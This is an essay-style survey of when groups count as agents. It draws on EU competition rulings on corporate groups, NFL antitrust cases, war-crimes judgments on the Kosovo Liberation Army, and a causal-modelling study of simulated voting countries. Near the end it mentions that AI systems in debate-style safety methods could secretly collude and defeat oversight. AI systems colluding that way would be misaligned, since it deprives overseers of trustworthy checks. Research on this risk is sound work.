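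If a parent owns all of a subsidiary's shares, the Court presumes that it exercises "decisive influence" over the subsidiary. The parent can rebut this presumption by proving that the subsidiary acts independently on the market. The Court held that all the economic, organizational and legal links between the companies are relevant, rejecting Akzo Nobel's argument that only influence over commercial policy, such as prices and distribution, should count. A parent is therefore unlikely to succeed merely by showing that its subsidiary sets its own prices. It would also need to explain, for example, who appoints the managers, who approves large investments and whether the subsidiary has ever acted against the parent's wishes.

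This rule combines formal and functional criteria. The Court treats share ownership, a formal fact that an official can look up, as evidence of a functional fact, who decides. The evidence can mislead, so the company has a chance to correct it. *Copperweld* gives a wholly owned subsidiary no such chance, because the parent's power to take control is enough, whether or not the parent uses it.

The reverse question, whether a subsidiary can be liable for what its parent did, arose in a lawsuit by a Spanish company, Sumal, which had bought two trucks from a subsidiary of Daimler. The Commission later found that Daimler had colluded on prices with 14 other truck makers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The victim of an infringement of EU competition law* (2021), Sumal sued the subsidiary for about €22,000, although the Commission's decision did not mention the subsidiary.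 The Court allowed such claims if the victim proves that economic, organizational and legal links unite the two companies, and that the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the subject of the infringement. Sumal would therefore normally have to show that the cartel covered the same products that the subsidiary sold.

The subsidiary can escape liability by showing either that it acted independently of Daimler or that it sold products unconnected with the cartel. It cannot deny that the cartel existed, because national courts may not contradict the Commission's finding.

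A further consequence, according to Araujo Boyd (2021) in *Of undertakings, legal entities and groups of companies*, is that a conglomerate can contain several economic units, and the same parent can belong to more than one of them. If a parent owns a truck maker and a hotel chain, it may form one unit with the truck maker and another with the hotel chain, in which case a truck buyer cannot sue the hotels over a cartel in trucks. Araujo Boyd adds that it is unclear how different two activities must be to count as separate units, and that merger law still seems to treat the whole conglomerate as one undertaking. Even an agreement between two units with the same parent might now fall under the rules against cartels.

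The Court went further in April 2026, in cases about power cable and cardboard cartels. EAPIL's *CJEU on Article 8(1) Brussels I bis in Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2026) explains that victims can sue several companies together in one company's home country if there are "serious indications" that the companies belong to the same undertaking. The *Akzo Nobel* presumption applies in these lawsuits too, and an intermediate holding company may be part of the undertaking. The Court also repeated that a parent may belong to several economic units, as Pérez-Llorca's *The Court of Justice of the European Union sets out the criteria* (2026) notes.

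Although a parent and its subsidiary can be one undertaking when a victim seeks compensation, the Court has refused to treat a corporate group as one unit for some other purposes. EAPIL mentions two such rulings, one about the delivery of legal documents and another about which court can hear a claim when jurisdiction depends on where the damage occurred.

### An agent for some matters but not others

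The NFL has a constitution, which the teams' owners can amend by a three-quarters vote, and a commissioner who can discipline teams and players. A team that dislikes its schedule still has to play the games. If a snowstorm closes a stadium, the league can move the game, even if nobody planned for that storm. The league can respond to new situations, which the rescuers on the beach could not do, so it has a good claim to be an agent for scheduling and discipline.

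But on other matters, the league makes no decision. For example, the Saints have a view on what they should charge for a seat, and the NFL has no separate view of its own. The table shows how the league's status as an agent might vary.

| Matter | Who decides | Status of the league or its teams |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling games | The league | Agent |
| Disciplining players and teams | The commissioner, under the constitution | Agent |
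| Licensing logos | NFL Properties, with the teams' authority | Coalition of teams acting through a joint company |
| Setting ticket prices and hiring coaches | Each team | Separate agents |

Licensing is the hardest case. CCBJ's *The Majority-Owned Venture* summarizes the Court as finding that NFL Properties lacked the unitary decision-making of a single entity. The teams owned their own logos and had separate interests in selling them, so it makes sense to call them a coalition. But a coalition has no procedure for making decisions for the whole, whereas NFL Properties could invite bids and choose a manufacturer for all 32 teams. By List and Pettit's standard, NFL Properties may well be a group agent. The teams are probably best described as a coalition that has created an agent for a limited purpose. Similarly, two hostile countries could set up a company to run a bridge between them,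 and the company could make decisions without turning the countries into one agent.

Whether the NFL counts as an agent therefore depends on the matter in question, so the test has to specify that matter. For example, an AI system would have to negotiate with the league about moving a game, but with the Saints about the price of their seats.

The US government proposed a test along these lines in *American Needle*. As the law firm Pillsbury describes it, rivals cannot conspire over part of their business if they have "effectively merged" that part, so that they no longer compete in it, and if the disputed restriction does not significantly affect competition elsewhere. The Court found it unnecessary to adopt the test. *Sumal* takes a similar position on corporate groups, identifying an undertaking by the activity in question.

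A dispute in Portuguese football shows how the same league can fill two roles. In April 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the professional league and the clubs in its top two divisions announced an agreement not to poach players. *The no-poach of players agreement concluded by Portuguese football clubs* (2026), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, reports the ruling that the agreement could be compatible with EU law. The law firm Garrigues notes that earlier cases concerned rules imposed by a sports governing body, whereas this one concerned an agreement between competing clubs, made in collaboration with their association. A league acts as a body with authority over its clubs when it imposes a rule on them, but is closer to a forum for rivals when it helps them make a deal.

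The teams, which are agents themselves, set ticket prices, so anyone who treated the league's view on prices as final would be overriding them. The NFL's lack of authority over prices therefore differs from the limits every agent has, like the chess club's lack of a plan for a flood. The owners could vote to give the league control over prices, but until then it has no such control.

A more serious worry is that almost any group will pass the test if we define its domain narrowly enough. The human chain on the beach could count as an agent for reaching one child on one afternoon. To prevent this, Pettit requires the domain to include a reasonable variety of situations. Scheduling a football season meets that requirement because it involves storms, injuries, television contracts and home games that clash with concerts.

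### Which duties a coalition can bear

If a group is an agent only for certain matters, it may also have duties only about those matters. In *Group Duties* (2019), the philosopher Stephanie Collins divides groups into collectives, coalitions and combinations. A collective, in her narrow sense, is a group with its own procedure for making decisions. The members of a coalition share a goal and work together toward it but have no such procedure. Any other set of agents, such as the customers in a shop, is a combination.

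Collins argues that only collectives can have duties as groups. Suppose a manufacturer licensed to make NFL hats uses forced labor. If NFL Properties is a collective, it may have a duty to end the contract, and the teams then have duties to use their positions in the company to bring that about. If the teams are only a coalition, the duties belong to each team separately. Collins thinks each team should then use "we-reasoning", which means working out what the teams could do together and playing its part on the presumption that the others will too.

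Before 1963 the teams made their own licensing arrangements, and for that purpose they were closer to a combination. Each team would have had to choose its best option given what it expected the others to do, which Collins calls "I-reasoning". For example, if a boycott works only when most teams join it, a team that expects to be alone may have no reason to start one under I-reasoning, but under we-reasoning it should be ready to do its part.

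Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, reaches a similar conclusion about states. In *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (2001), she argues that to bear duties, an institution must have an identity that does not depend on a particular set of members, a structure for making decisions, continuity over time and a conception of itself as a unit. The NFL meets these criteria, since it has stayed the same league as teams have joined, moved and changed owners. NFL Properties seems to meet them too, which is another reason to distinguish the company from the coalition of teams behind it.

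A "coalition of the willing" usually does not count as an agent. It is a group of states that come together temporarily for a particular purpose, such as those that invaded Iraq in 2003. In *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (2014), Erskine does not regard such groups as institutional agents, so they cannot bear duties in their own right. But she thinks their members' duties change because together they can do things that none of them could do alone. If the United Nations fails to protect a population from mass killing, states that could do so together may have a duty to form a coalition, and they can share responsibility for what follows.

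Collins and Erskine both deny that a coalition has duties of its own, but neither excuses its members. Collins is more concerned with how the members should reason about one another, and Erskine with how cooperation increases what they can do. Erskine's point applies to the hat license. One team that refused to deal with an abusive manufacturer might have little effect, but all 32 teams together controlled every official hat and could probably force it to change. A team would therefore have a poor excuse if it said that it could have achieved nothing alone.

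### Two groups with the same members

The league and NFL Properties can also illustrate Strohmaier's argument that groups with all the same members can be distinct. Suppose the 32 owners were the only members of both organizations, and met in one room as the league in the morning and as NFL Properties in the afternoon. Strohmaier appeals to Leibniz's law, the principle that a thing cannot differ from itself in its properties. Only the league could suspend a player and only NFL Properties could license a logo, so they must be two groups rather than one group with two names.

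Suppose the owners turn a hat manufacturer away without giving a reason. The league may be punishing it for bribing a referee, or NFL Properties may have found a better offer. An interpretivist considers only outward behavior, but the two groups behaved identically, because the same people carried out the same act.

An interpretivist can look for clues to which group acted, such as the name at the top of a letter. Strohmaier rules these out with examples like an unsigned invitation to the pub, which could have come from either of two university committees with the same members. The interpretivist can then appeal to what the groups would do if someone asked. The owners would say which group had turned the manufacturer away, and their tendency to give that answer is also a fact about behavior.

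Strohmaier designed his story of the two committees that end with a coin toss to block this reply. Nobody could have learned the committees' intentions beforehand, because those intentions depended on the toss, and neither committee exists afterwards to be asked.

Strohmaier thinks such cases favor functionalism because a functionalist can still examine what happens inside the meeting. In the hat example, an intention might belong to the league because the owners thought of themselves as the league, and this helped to produce the intention. Strohmaier offers this only as one possible account and accepts that a functionalist would need independent reasons for adopting it.

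The real league and its licensing company are easier to tell apart than Strohmaier's committees. They have different responsibilities, and NFL Properties' name on a license would show who granted it. Strohmaier stipulates that his committees consist only of their members, but he allows that a company's contracts and computer systems might be part of the company. His argument is therefore about what intentions are, and it does little to show that interpretivists would misjudge the NFL.

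It does suggest another way to describe a group that is an agent only for some matters. We can say that the owners belong to two groups, one that runs the games and another that sells the logos, rather than to one group whose status varies. Which description is better depends partly on how the two groups' decisions fit together. Suppose the league moves a game to London just after NFL Properties has promised a manufacturer that the game will be in New Orleans. It makes sense to treat the two organizations as parts of one agent if the owners have a regular way to notice and settle such conflicts, and as two agents if each organization keeps to its own decision.

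## An armed network without legal form (the Kosovo Liberation Army)

The Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA) was an ethnic Albanian guerrilla movement that fought Serbian forces in Kosovo in 1998 and 1999. Unlike the NFL, which has a public constitution, the KLA appeared in no public register. The Serbian authorities had banned it, and two of its leaders met European diplomats under the names "Number 3" and "Number 7". The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, still had to decide whether the KLA was organized enough to be a party to a war.

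### Why the judges needed an answer

In *Limaj* (2005), prosecutors charged three KLA members with murder, torture and cruel treatment at a prison camp in the village of Llapushnik. The tribunal could treat these acts as war crimes only if an armed conflict was under way at the time. Under a test from its earlier *Tadić* case, an armed conflict inside a state requires protracted armed violence between a government and an "organized armed group", or between such groups. Judges presume that a government's forces are organized, so the parties disputed whether the KLA was organized and how intense the fighting was.

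The test separates armed conflict from banditry, brief uprisings and terrorism, which the laws of war do not cover. In *Haradinaj*, a later case against KLA commanders, the ICTY (2008) explained that a conflict can exist only between parties organized enough to confront each other by military means. The defense in *Limaj* argued for a stricter test, under which a group must also understand the basic rules of war, be able to teach them to its fighters and have a way to punish violations. The judges held that "some degree of organisation" was enough, and that this could be less than the degree needed to convict a commander for his subordinates' crimes. They noted that the governments drafting the 1949 Geneva Conventions had considered, but left out, a requirement that rebels have a state-like organization.

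The trial gave KLA veterans a reason to describe their army as disorganized. According to IWPR, a news organization that covered the tribunal, the case against Fatmir Limaj depended partly on showing that he belonged to a chain of command. In January 2005, SENSE, another news agency at the tribunal, reported that former KLA chief of staff Sylejman Selimi had retracted earlier statements calling Limaj a commander and now said that Limaj's alleged units "did not have a commander". The NFL's teams, by contrast, had claimed to be a single actor when that would have protected them.

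### Five kinds of evidence

The tribunal used a list of indicators, none of them essential. Its judgment in *Boškoski* (2008) sorted them into five categories: command structure, organized operations, logistics, discipline and the ability to speak with one voice. The case (in edited form in the ICRC's *Prosecutor v. Ljube Boškoski Johan Tarčulovski*) arose from fighting in Macedonia in 2001 between the security forces and another ethnic Albanian group, the National Liberation Army. The defense called the group's units criminal gangs, according to a summary in the Legal Tools Database. The judges found the group organized enough. Quimbee's *Prosecutor v. Boškoski & Tarčulovski* describes a chain of command that extended from its leader to 2,500 fighters in four brigades.

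The KLA was harder to assess because it was changing quickly. Its governing body, the General Staff, had eight members in May 1998. The ICTY found in *Limaj* that the General Staff appointed the commanders of the KLA's zones, who generally followed its directions. For example, a local meeting nominated Selimi to command the Drenica zone, but the General Staff had to approve him. By the end of June, soldiers were receiving regulations under which orders were "not for discussion".

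Other evidence suggested a much looser network. The General Staff had no fixed base and met irregularly, and some of its members lived abroad. Jakup Krasniqi, a member, testified that villagers had formed their own defense units that spring, often electing a commander, and that the KLA's command structure was "horizontal" until August. American sources called the structure "a mystery". The *Limaj* judges answered that an underground army has good reason to hide its hierarchy. This explains why outsiders saw no chain of command but does not show that one existed, so the finding had to rest on the appointments and orders.

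In *Haradinaj*, the ICTY found that the General Staff had hardly been involved in the KLA's growth in early 1998 in Dukagjin, an area of western Kosovo. The judges gave weight to whom people obeyed, whatever his title. Fighters in Dukagjin treated Ramush Haradinaj, one of the accused, as their commander before he officially held the post. In mid-April he announced a commander for 25 villages, and a witness said people accepted his authority to do so.

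The KLA could also carry out planned operations. It used hit-and-run attacks to spread the police thin, and in mid-May it closed two main roads to the city of Peja. But on July 19, local fighters attacked the town of Rahovec without the General Staff's permission. The General Staff then backed the attack, and the KLA held the town for two days. Approving an attack afterward is weaker evidence of central control than ordering it, though it shows that the General Staff could adopt a plan it had not made.

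The KLA's supplies came mostly from Albania, where crowds had looted army barracks in 1997. Villagers walked over the mountains to fetch weapons, and on one trip some five KLA soldiers escorted a group of about 500. Emigrants paid for much of this through a fund that the General Staff controlled. But many local commanders had to find their own weapons, and some accepted only recruits who brought one. Radios were so scarce that a few units signaled by gunshot. Uniforms varied, but the *Limaj* judges gave this little weight because uniforms had little bearing on how the KLA functioned. For the same reason, uniforms would not matter under a functional criterion of group agency.

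The evidence on discipline was the weakest. A program of May 13, 1998, created military police who could imprison soldiers for leaving the front line without permission. But Peter Bouckaert of Human Rights Watch testified that his organization had documented no case of the KLA punishing its own troops between February and November. Limaj said he could expel a soldier from his unit but could not stop him from joining another. The judges in *Limaj* treated the creation of the military police as clear evidence of growing organization, even though they could not tell whether anyone had consistently enforced the rules. That seems generous, since an unenforced rule shows only what the leaders wanted. The judges in *Haradinaj* did not mention discipline when they summed up their reasons.

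Finally, the KLA issued dozens of communiqués, and from June 11 it had an official spokesman, Krasniqi. In July its representatives met European diplomats three times. They said that the KLA would give up conventional war for guerrilla actions, and that it would hold back only if the Yugoslav army withdrew, expelled people returned and Serbian checkpoints were removed. The *Limaj* judges concluded that the KLA could "speak with one voice". However, a zone commander occasionally issued a communiqué without the General Staff's knowledge, and Krasniqi admitted that communiqués exaggerated how organized the KLA was.

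The judges in *Limaj* found that the KLA was an organized armed group before the end of May 1998, and those in *Haradinaj* found that it was one by April 22. The findings are compatible, but both are less secure than the evidence from that summer might suggest, because the spokesman, the regulations and the talks with diplomats all came after May. The *Haradinaj* judges described the KLA's organization in the villages in April as "mainly spontaneous and rudimentary", with a central command only in its first stages.

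### The legal test and group agency

The tribunal's indicators overlap with the conditions for group agency, but they serve a different purpose.

| Legal indicator | Closest condition for group agency | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Command structure | A way to make decisions in new situations | Judges ask who gives orders, not whether the group's judgments are consistent |
| Organized operations | Acting on goals and representations | Only military operations count |
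| Logistics | None | A group can be an agent without weapons or supplies |
| Discipline | Members go along with the group's decisions | It also bears on whether the group can obey the laws of war |
| One voice | Conversability | Judges look especially for an ability to negotiate, for instance over a ceasefire |

Logistics matters legally because a group without the weapons to fight a war, such as a chess club, cannot be a party to an armed conflict even if it is an agent. The laws of war also impose duties, such as treating prisoners humanely, so a Case Matrix Network checklist for war crimes lawyers includes evidence that a force can meet the minimum standards of those laws. *Limaj* shows, however, that judges need not insist on proof that the force punishes violations.

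The legal test is easier to pass in another respect. It is unclear from the two KLA judgments how the General Staff's eight members settled disagreements. They may have voted, or one of them may have dictated every decision. An army under a dictator can have an excellent command structure, but Pettit would not say it has a mind of its own, any more than a people under Hobbes's king does. The legal test therefore supports the claim that the KLA could act as a unit, but not the stronger claim that its decisions were more than those of a few leaders.

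The judges did not treat robustness as a separate indicator, but the KLA's robustness faced a severe test in early March 1998, when a Serbian attack killed Adem Jashari, its commander since its founding. Azem Syla replaced him, and the KLA continued to grow, adding zones and thousands of volunteers by the end of May while keeping its goal of ending Serbian rule. This is better evidence of a lasting group than any document, though a shared wish to resist Serbian forces would also have kept many separate village units fighting.

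The *Limaj* judges also had to separate the KLA's acts from those of its members. Prosecutors had charged crimes against humanity, which require a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The judges did not have to find a policy of attacking civilians, but they considered such a policy important evidence. They found that the KLA had a policy of targeting suspected collaborators, which its communiqués supported with phrases such as "death to enemies and traitors", but no policy of targeting civilians in general. Some soldiers had abducted people out of personal revenge, and the KLA was too weak to control them. French's account of companies would draw a similar line between a group's decisions and its members' private acts. But a company's lawyers could settle the matter from its rules, whereas the judges had to infer the KLA's policy from its statements and from which prisoners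 it released.

### Al-Qaeda and the drug cartels

A movement can share a name and an enemy without having a leadership that decides for all of it. *Boškoski* suggests asking whether a group's leaders ordered its terrorist attacks as part of a strategy or members decided on them on their own. Before 2001, al-Qaeda had a leadership under Osama bin Laden that ran training camps and planned attacks. Later, groups in Yemen, Somalia and North Africa pledged allegiance to it but mostly raised their own money and chose their own targets. In 2013 its leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ordered its Iraqi branch to withdraw from Syria. The branch refused, and al-Qaeda disowned it the next year.

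This refusal suggests that al-Qaeda and its affiliates were a coalition rather than one agent, although each affiliate may well have been an agent itself. The U.S. government has long claimed to be in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and "associated forces". In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the minimum protections of the Geneva Conventions applied to that conflict, without examining how organized the network was. Many lawyers prefer to assess each affiliate separately, because an attack by the Yemeni branch is poor evidence of what the North African branch has decided.

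A similar dispute began in September 2025, when the U.S. military started attacking boats that it said were carrying drugs. The following month, the Trump administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels it had designated as terrorist organizations. The administration argued that the cartels are organized, armed and active across borders, and that their drugs kill so many Americans that trafficking amounts to an armed attack. If there is an armed conflict, the laws of war may allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat.

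Critics answer that selling drugs, however deadly, is not armed violence against the United States, and that the cartels and American forces had not engaged in sustained fighting. They add that one government's decision to designate a cartel as a terrorist group does not show that the cartel has a military command. Without an armed conflict, officials may generally use lethal force only against an imminent threat to life. The Venezuelan Cartel de los Soles, one of the designated groups, illustrates the problem with a formal criterion, because many specialists regard the name as a label for corrupt officers rather than for an organization.

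The critics have the stronger case on the *Tadić* test, because it requires both organization and intense violence. Some cartels have clear hierarchies and could well be group agents, but that would meet at most the organization requirement. In *Boškoski*, state officials wanted the judges to see an armed group as a gang, whereas in 2025 a government wanted to treat gangs as armies. Each side labeled its opponents to fit the legal result it wanted, so the labels don't show how the groups worked.

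### Rovane on rational unity

*What kinds of groups are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin 2022) summarizes the philosopher Carol Rovane's account of agency, in which there is an agent wherever there is a commitment to meeting the requirements of individual rationality. An agent must resolve conflicts among its beliefs, accept what follows from them and put its preferences in order. A group can have this commitment without a register or a chain of command. The commitment also sets the agent's boundary, so people belong to a group agent insofar as they take part in this effort to reach a single rational point of view.

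The KLA's leaders showed some signs of a commitment to consistency. In April 1998 the General Staff condemned violence against civilians, yet the KLA was threatening to kill collaborators, many of whom were civilians. Krasniqi tried to reconcile these positions by treating collaborators as a separate category, which let him say the KLA did not "deal with civilians". The *Limaj* judges rejected that distinction, finding that the people the KLA abducted as collaborators were generally civilians. Still, someone with no commitment to consistency would not have needed the distinction. Rovane's requirements concern whether an agent's views fit together, so an agent with a cruel policy can meet them.

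On Rovane's account, the answer is different for the villages in March and April. Residents of each village organized night guards and checkpoints, and a village whose residents planned together might itself have been an agent. But if one village wanted to keep its weapons and another wanted to borrow them, there was at first little sign that they tried to decide together whose need came first. On this account, the KLA became a larger agent only as people began to settle such conflicts from the point of view of the whole army. A soldier who abducted a neighbor out of revenge was not part of that agent when he did so, even if he was wearing a KLA uniform.

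Lewis-Martin objects that commitment does not distinguish a group's members from its sympathizers. An emigrant in Switzerland who sent money to the KLA might have been more committed to its cause than a reluctant recruit. Rovane could reply that caring about a cause is different from joining in a group's reasoning about what to do. This reply excludes the donor, but it also seems to exclude a recruit who only followed orders. Only a few dozen commanders might then count as members of the KLA, which fits the evidence about who made decisions but not the ordinary idea of an army.

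Lewis-Martin also thinks that Rovane models agency too closely on human minds, because groups cannot literally have beliefs. List and Pettit would answer that a group's adopted judgments can play the role of beliefs, so this objection also requires rejecting their functional definition.

### A group that keeps itself going

Lewis-Martin's own account comes from enactivism, an approach to the mind that starts from how living things maintain themselves. Its two main conditions are operational closure and precariousness. A system is operationally closed if its processes sustain one another, as a plant's roots, stem and leaves do. The sun keeps a plant alive but is not part of it, because the plant does nothing to sustain the sun. A system is precarious if its processes would stop or run down without one another's support. An agent must also act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals, but it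 does not need beliefs or even human members, so the account could apply to networks of AI agents.

By the summer of 1998, the KLA's fundraising and fighting sustained each other in a loop. Donations bought weapons, which fighters used to hold territory and protect supply routes. Communiqués publicized the fighting, which brought in recruits and more donations. The units would have run short of ammunition without the money, and donors would have had less reason to give if the fighting had stopped. The looted barracks in Albania were outside this loop because they supplied the KLA without depending on it.

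The account also explains why the early village guards were not yet one agent. In Lewis-Martin's example, a couple, John and Jane, agree to paint their house together, but they do not form a group agent because Jane can carry on painting if John is injured. Similarly, if one village had given up its night guard in March, the next could have kept its own. Al-Qaeda's affiliates could also raise money and fight without help from the center, so they look more like John and Jane than like the KLA in July.

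However, the loop of mutual support extended beyond the KLA. Serbian attacks on Drenica in February and March killed 83 people and drove many others to join the KLA. KLA attacks then led the Serbian side to send more forces. Each side's campaign helped sustain the other's, and the Serbian campaign would have wound down without an enemy. By the two main conditions, the KLA and its enemy's campaign could count as a single system.

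Lewis-Martin can reply that this larger system is not an agent because it has no goal of its own. The KLA wanted the Serbian forces to leave, and those forces wanted to destroy the KLA. This is a good answer, but it means that self-maintenance alone cannot set the boundary between two enemies. We also have to know whose goals each process serves, which brings back List and Pettit's question of how a group forms its goals.

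Lewis-Martin's account also counts some groups as agents that theirs excludes. He counts the rescuers' human chain because it fails if someone in the middle lets go, and he thinks it does not matter that the chain lasts only a few minutes. A village guard whose members depended on one another for a single night could qualify too. On that view, Kosovo in April 1998 may have contained hundreds of short-lived armed agents, but a diplomat seeking a ceasefire would still have needed someone who could answer for more than one village.

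## Simulated countries and the measurement of collective agency

Researchers can change a simulated group and rerun the simulation to see whether the group adapts, unlike the judges in the KLA cases, who could not rerun the war under a different General Staff. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) uses such changes to measure how closely a group behaves like a single agent.

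Jørgensen and colleagues test whether a group is an agent by comparing two models of it. The detailed model treats every member as a separate decision-maker, while the simple one treats the group as one rational actor with a goal. If a change such as a new tax has the same effects in both models, the group counts as an agent. If the simple model's predictions are only roughly right, the group is an agent to a lesser degree. They developed the test because they worry that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a larger agent with goals that none of them has.

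### What the causal test requires

The test builds on causal games, which Hammond and others introduced in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A causal game is a diagram of a situation in which agents make decisions, with arrows showing what affects what. It can also show each agent's policy, or rule for deciding, and what would lead the agent to change it. For example, an ice cream seller whose policy is to charge more on hot days is following it when she raises her price in a heat wave, but she might change it if a rival opened next door.

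A rationality relation specifies which policies a rational agent with a certain goal could adopt in each situation. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use the best-response relation, which allows only the policies with the highest expected payoff given what everyone else is doing. Something is an agent relative to a goal if it adopts one of the allowed policies in every situation. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had similarly defined agents as, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

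Taken literally, the best-response test is too easy to pass. Even a rock passes if we suppose it is indifferent to everything, because then whatever it does is a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two situations. This excludes the rock, but a river would still pass if we suppose it is indifferent too, because it takes a different course over different ground. The definition is informative only once someone names a specific goal and checks that goal's predictions.

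The last ingredient is causal abstraction, a way of checking a simple model against a detailed one. First, make a change in the detailed model, work out the result and summarize it. Then translate the change into the simple model's terms, make it there and work out the result again. The simple model is a valid abstraction if the two results agree for every change that has a translation. In symbols, for every such change *y*,

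τ(result of *y* in the detailed model) = result of ω(*y*) in the simple model,

where τ summarizes results and ω translates changes. If the results depend on chance, their probabilities have to agree.

### A learner with two parts

Jørgensen and colleagues' smallest example is the actor-critic learner, a common design for software that learns from rewards. The critic aims only to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither part tries to maximize the actual reward.

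Suppose the actor can go left or right. Going right opens a door 70 percent of the time, and going left opens it 20 percent of the time. The learner receives a reward with probability 0.9 if the door opens and 0.1 if it stays shut. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for going right and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for going left, so the actor goes right. If the two reward probabilities are swapped, so that a shut door is rewarded more often, the predictions become 0.34 for right and 0.74 for left, and the actor goes left.

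A single agent that wanted the reward would have made the same two choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in their one-step version of the learner, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction. The proof settles the puzzle of why the learner as a whole clearly acts as if it had an incentive to influence the door, when a standard analysis of its parts suggests that neither has one. Kenton and colleagues had suggested the one-agent model as an alternative description but did not explain what justified it.

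The simple model has no critic, so it cannot predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If a programmer fixes the critic's predictions in favor of going left, the actor will go left whatever the rewards are. The learner can still be an agent, since a drug can distort a person's judgment in much the same way. But the claim that the learner seeks reward holds only for changes to the door and the rewards.

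### Shared goals and fixed parts

Members can also share a goal without forming an agent. In a story that fits another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two rescuers have to carry a boat to the water, and neither can lift it alone. The short path is worth 2 to each of them, the long path is worth 1, and choosing different paths is worth nothing. If each expects the other to take the long path, both will take it. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by switching alone. A single agent controlling both rescuers would always take the short path, so the one-agent model wrongly rules out the long one.

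If each rescuer chooses as though the other will adapt to the choice, both take the short path and the one-agent model becomes correct. Whether the pair forms an agent therefore depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want. This resembles Tuomela's distinction between the I-mode and the we-mode.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts ever changes its policy in response to circumstances. A non-trivial agent's policy has to vary, and every change in the simple model must correspond to some change in the detailed one. If the parts keep the same policies whatever happens, the group does too.

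The proof also requires that the simple model keep all the information that the group acts on. Otherwise, fixed parts can look adaptive. Suppose some clerks approve every loan application below $1,000 and reject the rest. If the simple model records only that an application arrived, a rise in the typical amount requested will look like a stricter lending policy, although the clerks are following the same rule.

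The proposition is consistent with the earlier conclusion about special purpose vehicles, whose trustees only follow fixed rules. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could also help with AI safety methods in which two AI systems argue against each other, because those methods fail if the two secretly work together. However, the proposition covers only systems that do not adapt, and systems that adapt to each other are more worrying.

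### Five countries that vote on pollution

The paper's experiment simulates five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, from 99 in the smallest to 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, presumably because it comes with production, but the world's total pollution harms them. Jørgensen and colleagues then reduce how much citizens benefit from polluting, as a tax or a campaign might, and observe how the countries respond.

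In the simple model, each country is one actor with the utility function

U<sub>c</sub> = A<sub>c</sub>q<sub>c</sub> − B<sub>c</sub>q<sub>c</sub><sup>2</sup> − D<sub>c</sub>Q<sup>2</sup>.

Here q<sub>c</sub> is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total. A<sub>c</sub> is the initial benefit of polluting, B<sub>c</sub> determines how quickly the benefit tapers off, and D<sub>c</sub> is the harm from the world total. Each citizen's utility has the same form, but citizens have their own values for the three numbers.

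A country chooses q<sub>c</sub> while taking the other countries' pollution as given. An extra unit of its own pollution adds one unit to the total, so its utility is highest where A<sub>c</sub> − 2B<sub>c</sub>q<sub>c</sub> − 2D<sub>c</sub>Q = 0. Dividing by 2B<sub>c</sub> and rearranging gives

q<sub>c</sub> = A<sub>c</sub>/(2B<sub>c</sub>) − (D<sub>c</sub>/B<sub>c</sub>)Q.

Adding up this equation for all the countries gives an equation for the total, whose solution is

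Q = ½ Σ(A<sub>c</sub>/B<sub>c</sub>) / (1 + Σ(D<sub>c</sub>/B<sub>c</sub>)).

At these levels no country can do better by changing its pollution alone, so they form a Nash equilibrium.

If two countries have A/B of 10 and 6, and D/B of 0.5 each, total pollution is ½ × 16 / (1 + 1) = 4. The first country pollutes 5 − 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the second 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1. If a tax then lowers the first country's A/B from 10 to 8, the total falls to 3.5 and the first country cuts its pollution to 2.25. The second country raises its own from 1 to 1.25, because extra pollution does less harm when the total is lower. The test is whether the simple model can predict reactions like this when the countries' decisions really come from their citizens' votes.

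Only the ratios A/B and D/B affect the outcome, so Jørgensen and colleagues estimate those. They find a country's D/B from how it reacts when only other countries' citizens change their preferences. They then train a neural network on 1,000 sets of changes to work out each country's A/B, and test its predictions on 500 new sets. For comparison, a baseline always predicts that pollution levels will stay the same. The table gives the average errors, summed over the five countries.

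| Voting rule | How a country sets its pollution | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) | Maximizes citizens' total utility, with payments that make honesty their best policy | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median voting | Takes the middle vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | Follows one citizen, chosen by lot | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The one-agent model removes 95 percent of the baseline's error under VCG and about 89 percent under median voting. It does worse than the baseline in all five countries under the random dictator.

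The VCG result is a check on the method, because the citizens' utilities add up to an expression of the same form as the country's utility. The one-agent model is therefore exactly right by construction, and the remaining error comes from estimating it. Median voting is more informative because nothing guarantees that the model will fit. A country split between two very different camps would be a harder test, since the citizens' preferences here all have the same form and come from the same fairly narrow ranges. The citizen with the middle vote is therefore likely to resemble the others.

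On each draw under the random dictator rule, one citizen decides for the whole country, so the country behaves like a single rational actor. But the next draw may pick someone with different preferences. Nobody could predict the outcome accurately without knowing who had been drawn, which is why even the baseline's error is nearly four times as large as under the other rules. The result is easy to misread because the scoring penalizes any kind of randomness. A poker player who bluffs at random is an agent, but would also score badly.

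If the same citizen ruled a country every time, the one-agent model would again be exactly right. Such a country would look like a perfect group agent, although Pettit would say the ruler is the only agent, as in Hobbes's theory of kings. The test measures whether a group acts as one agent, but not whether its decisions are just one person's.

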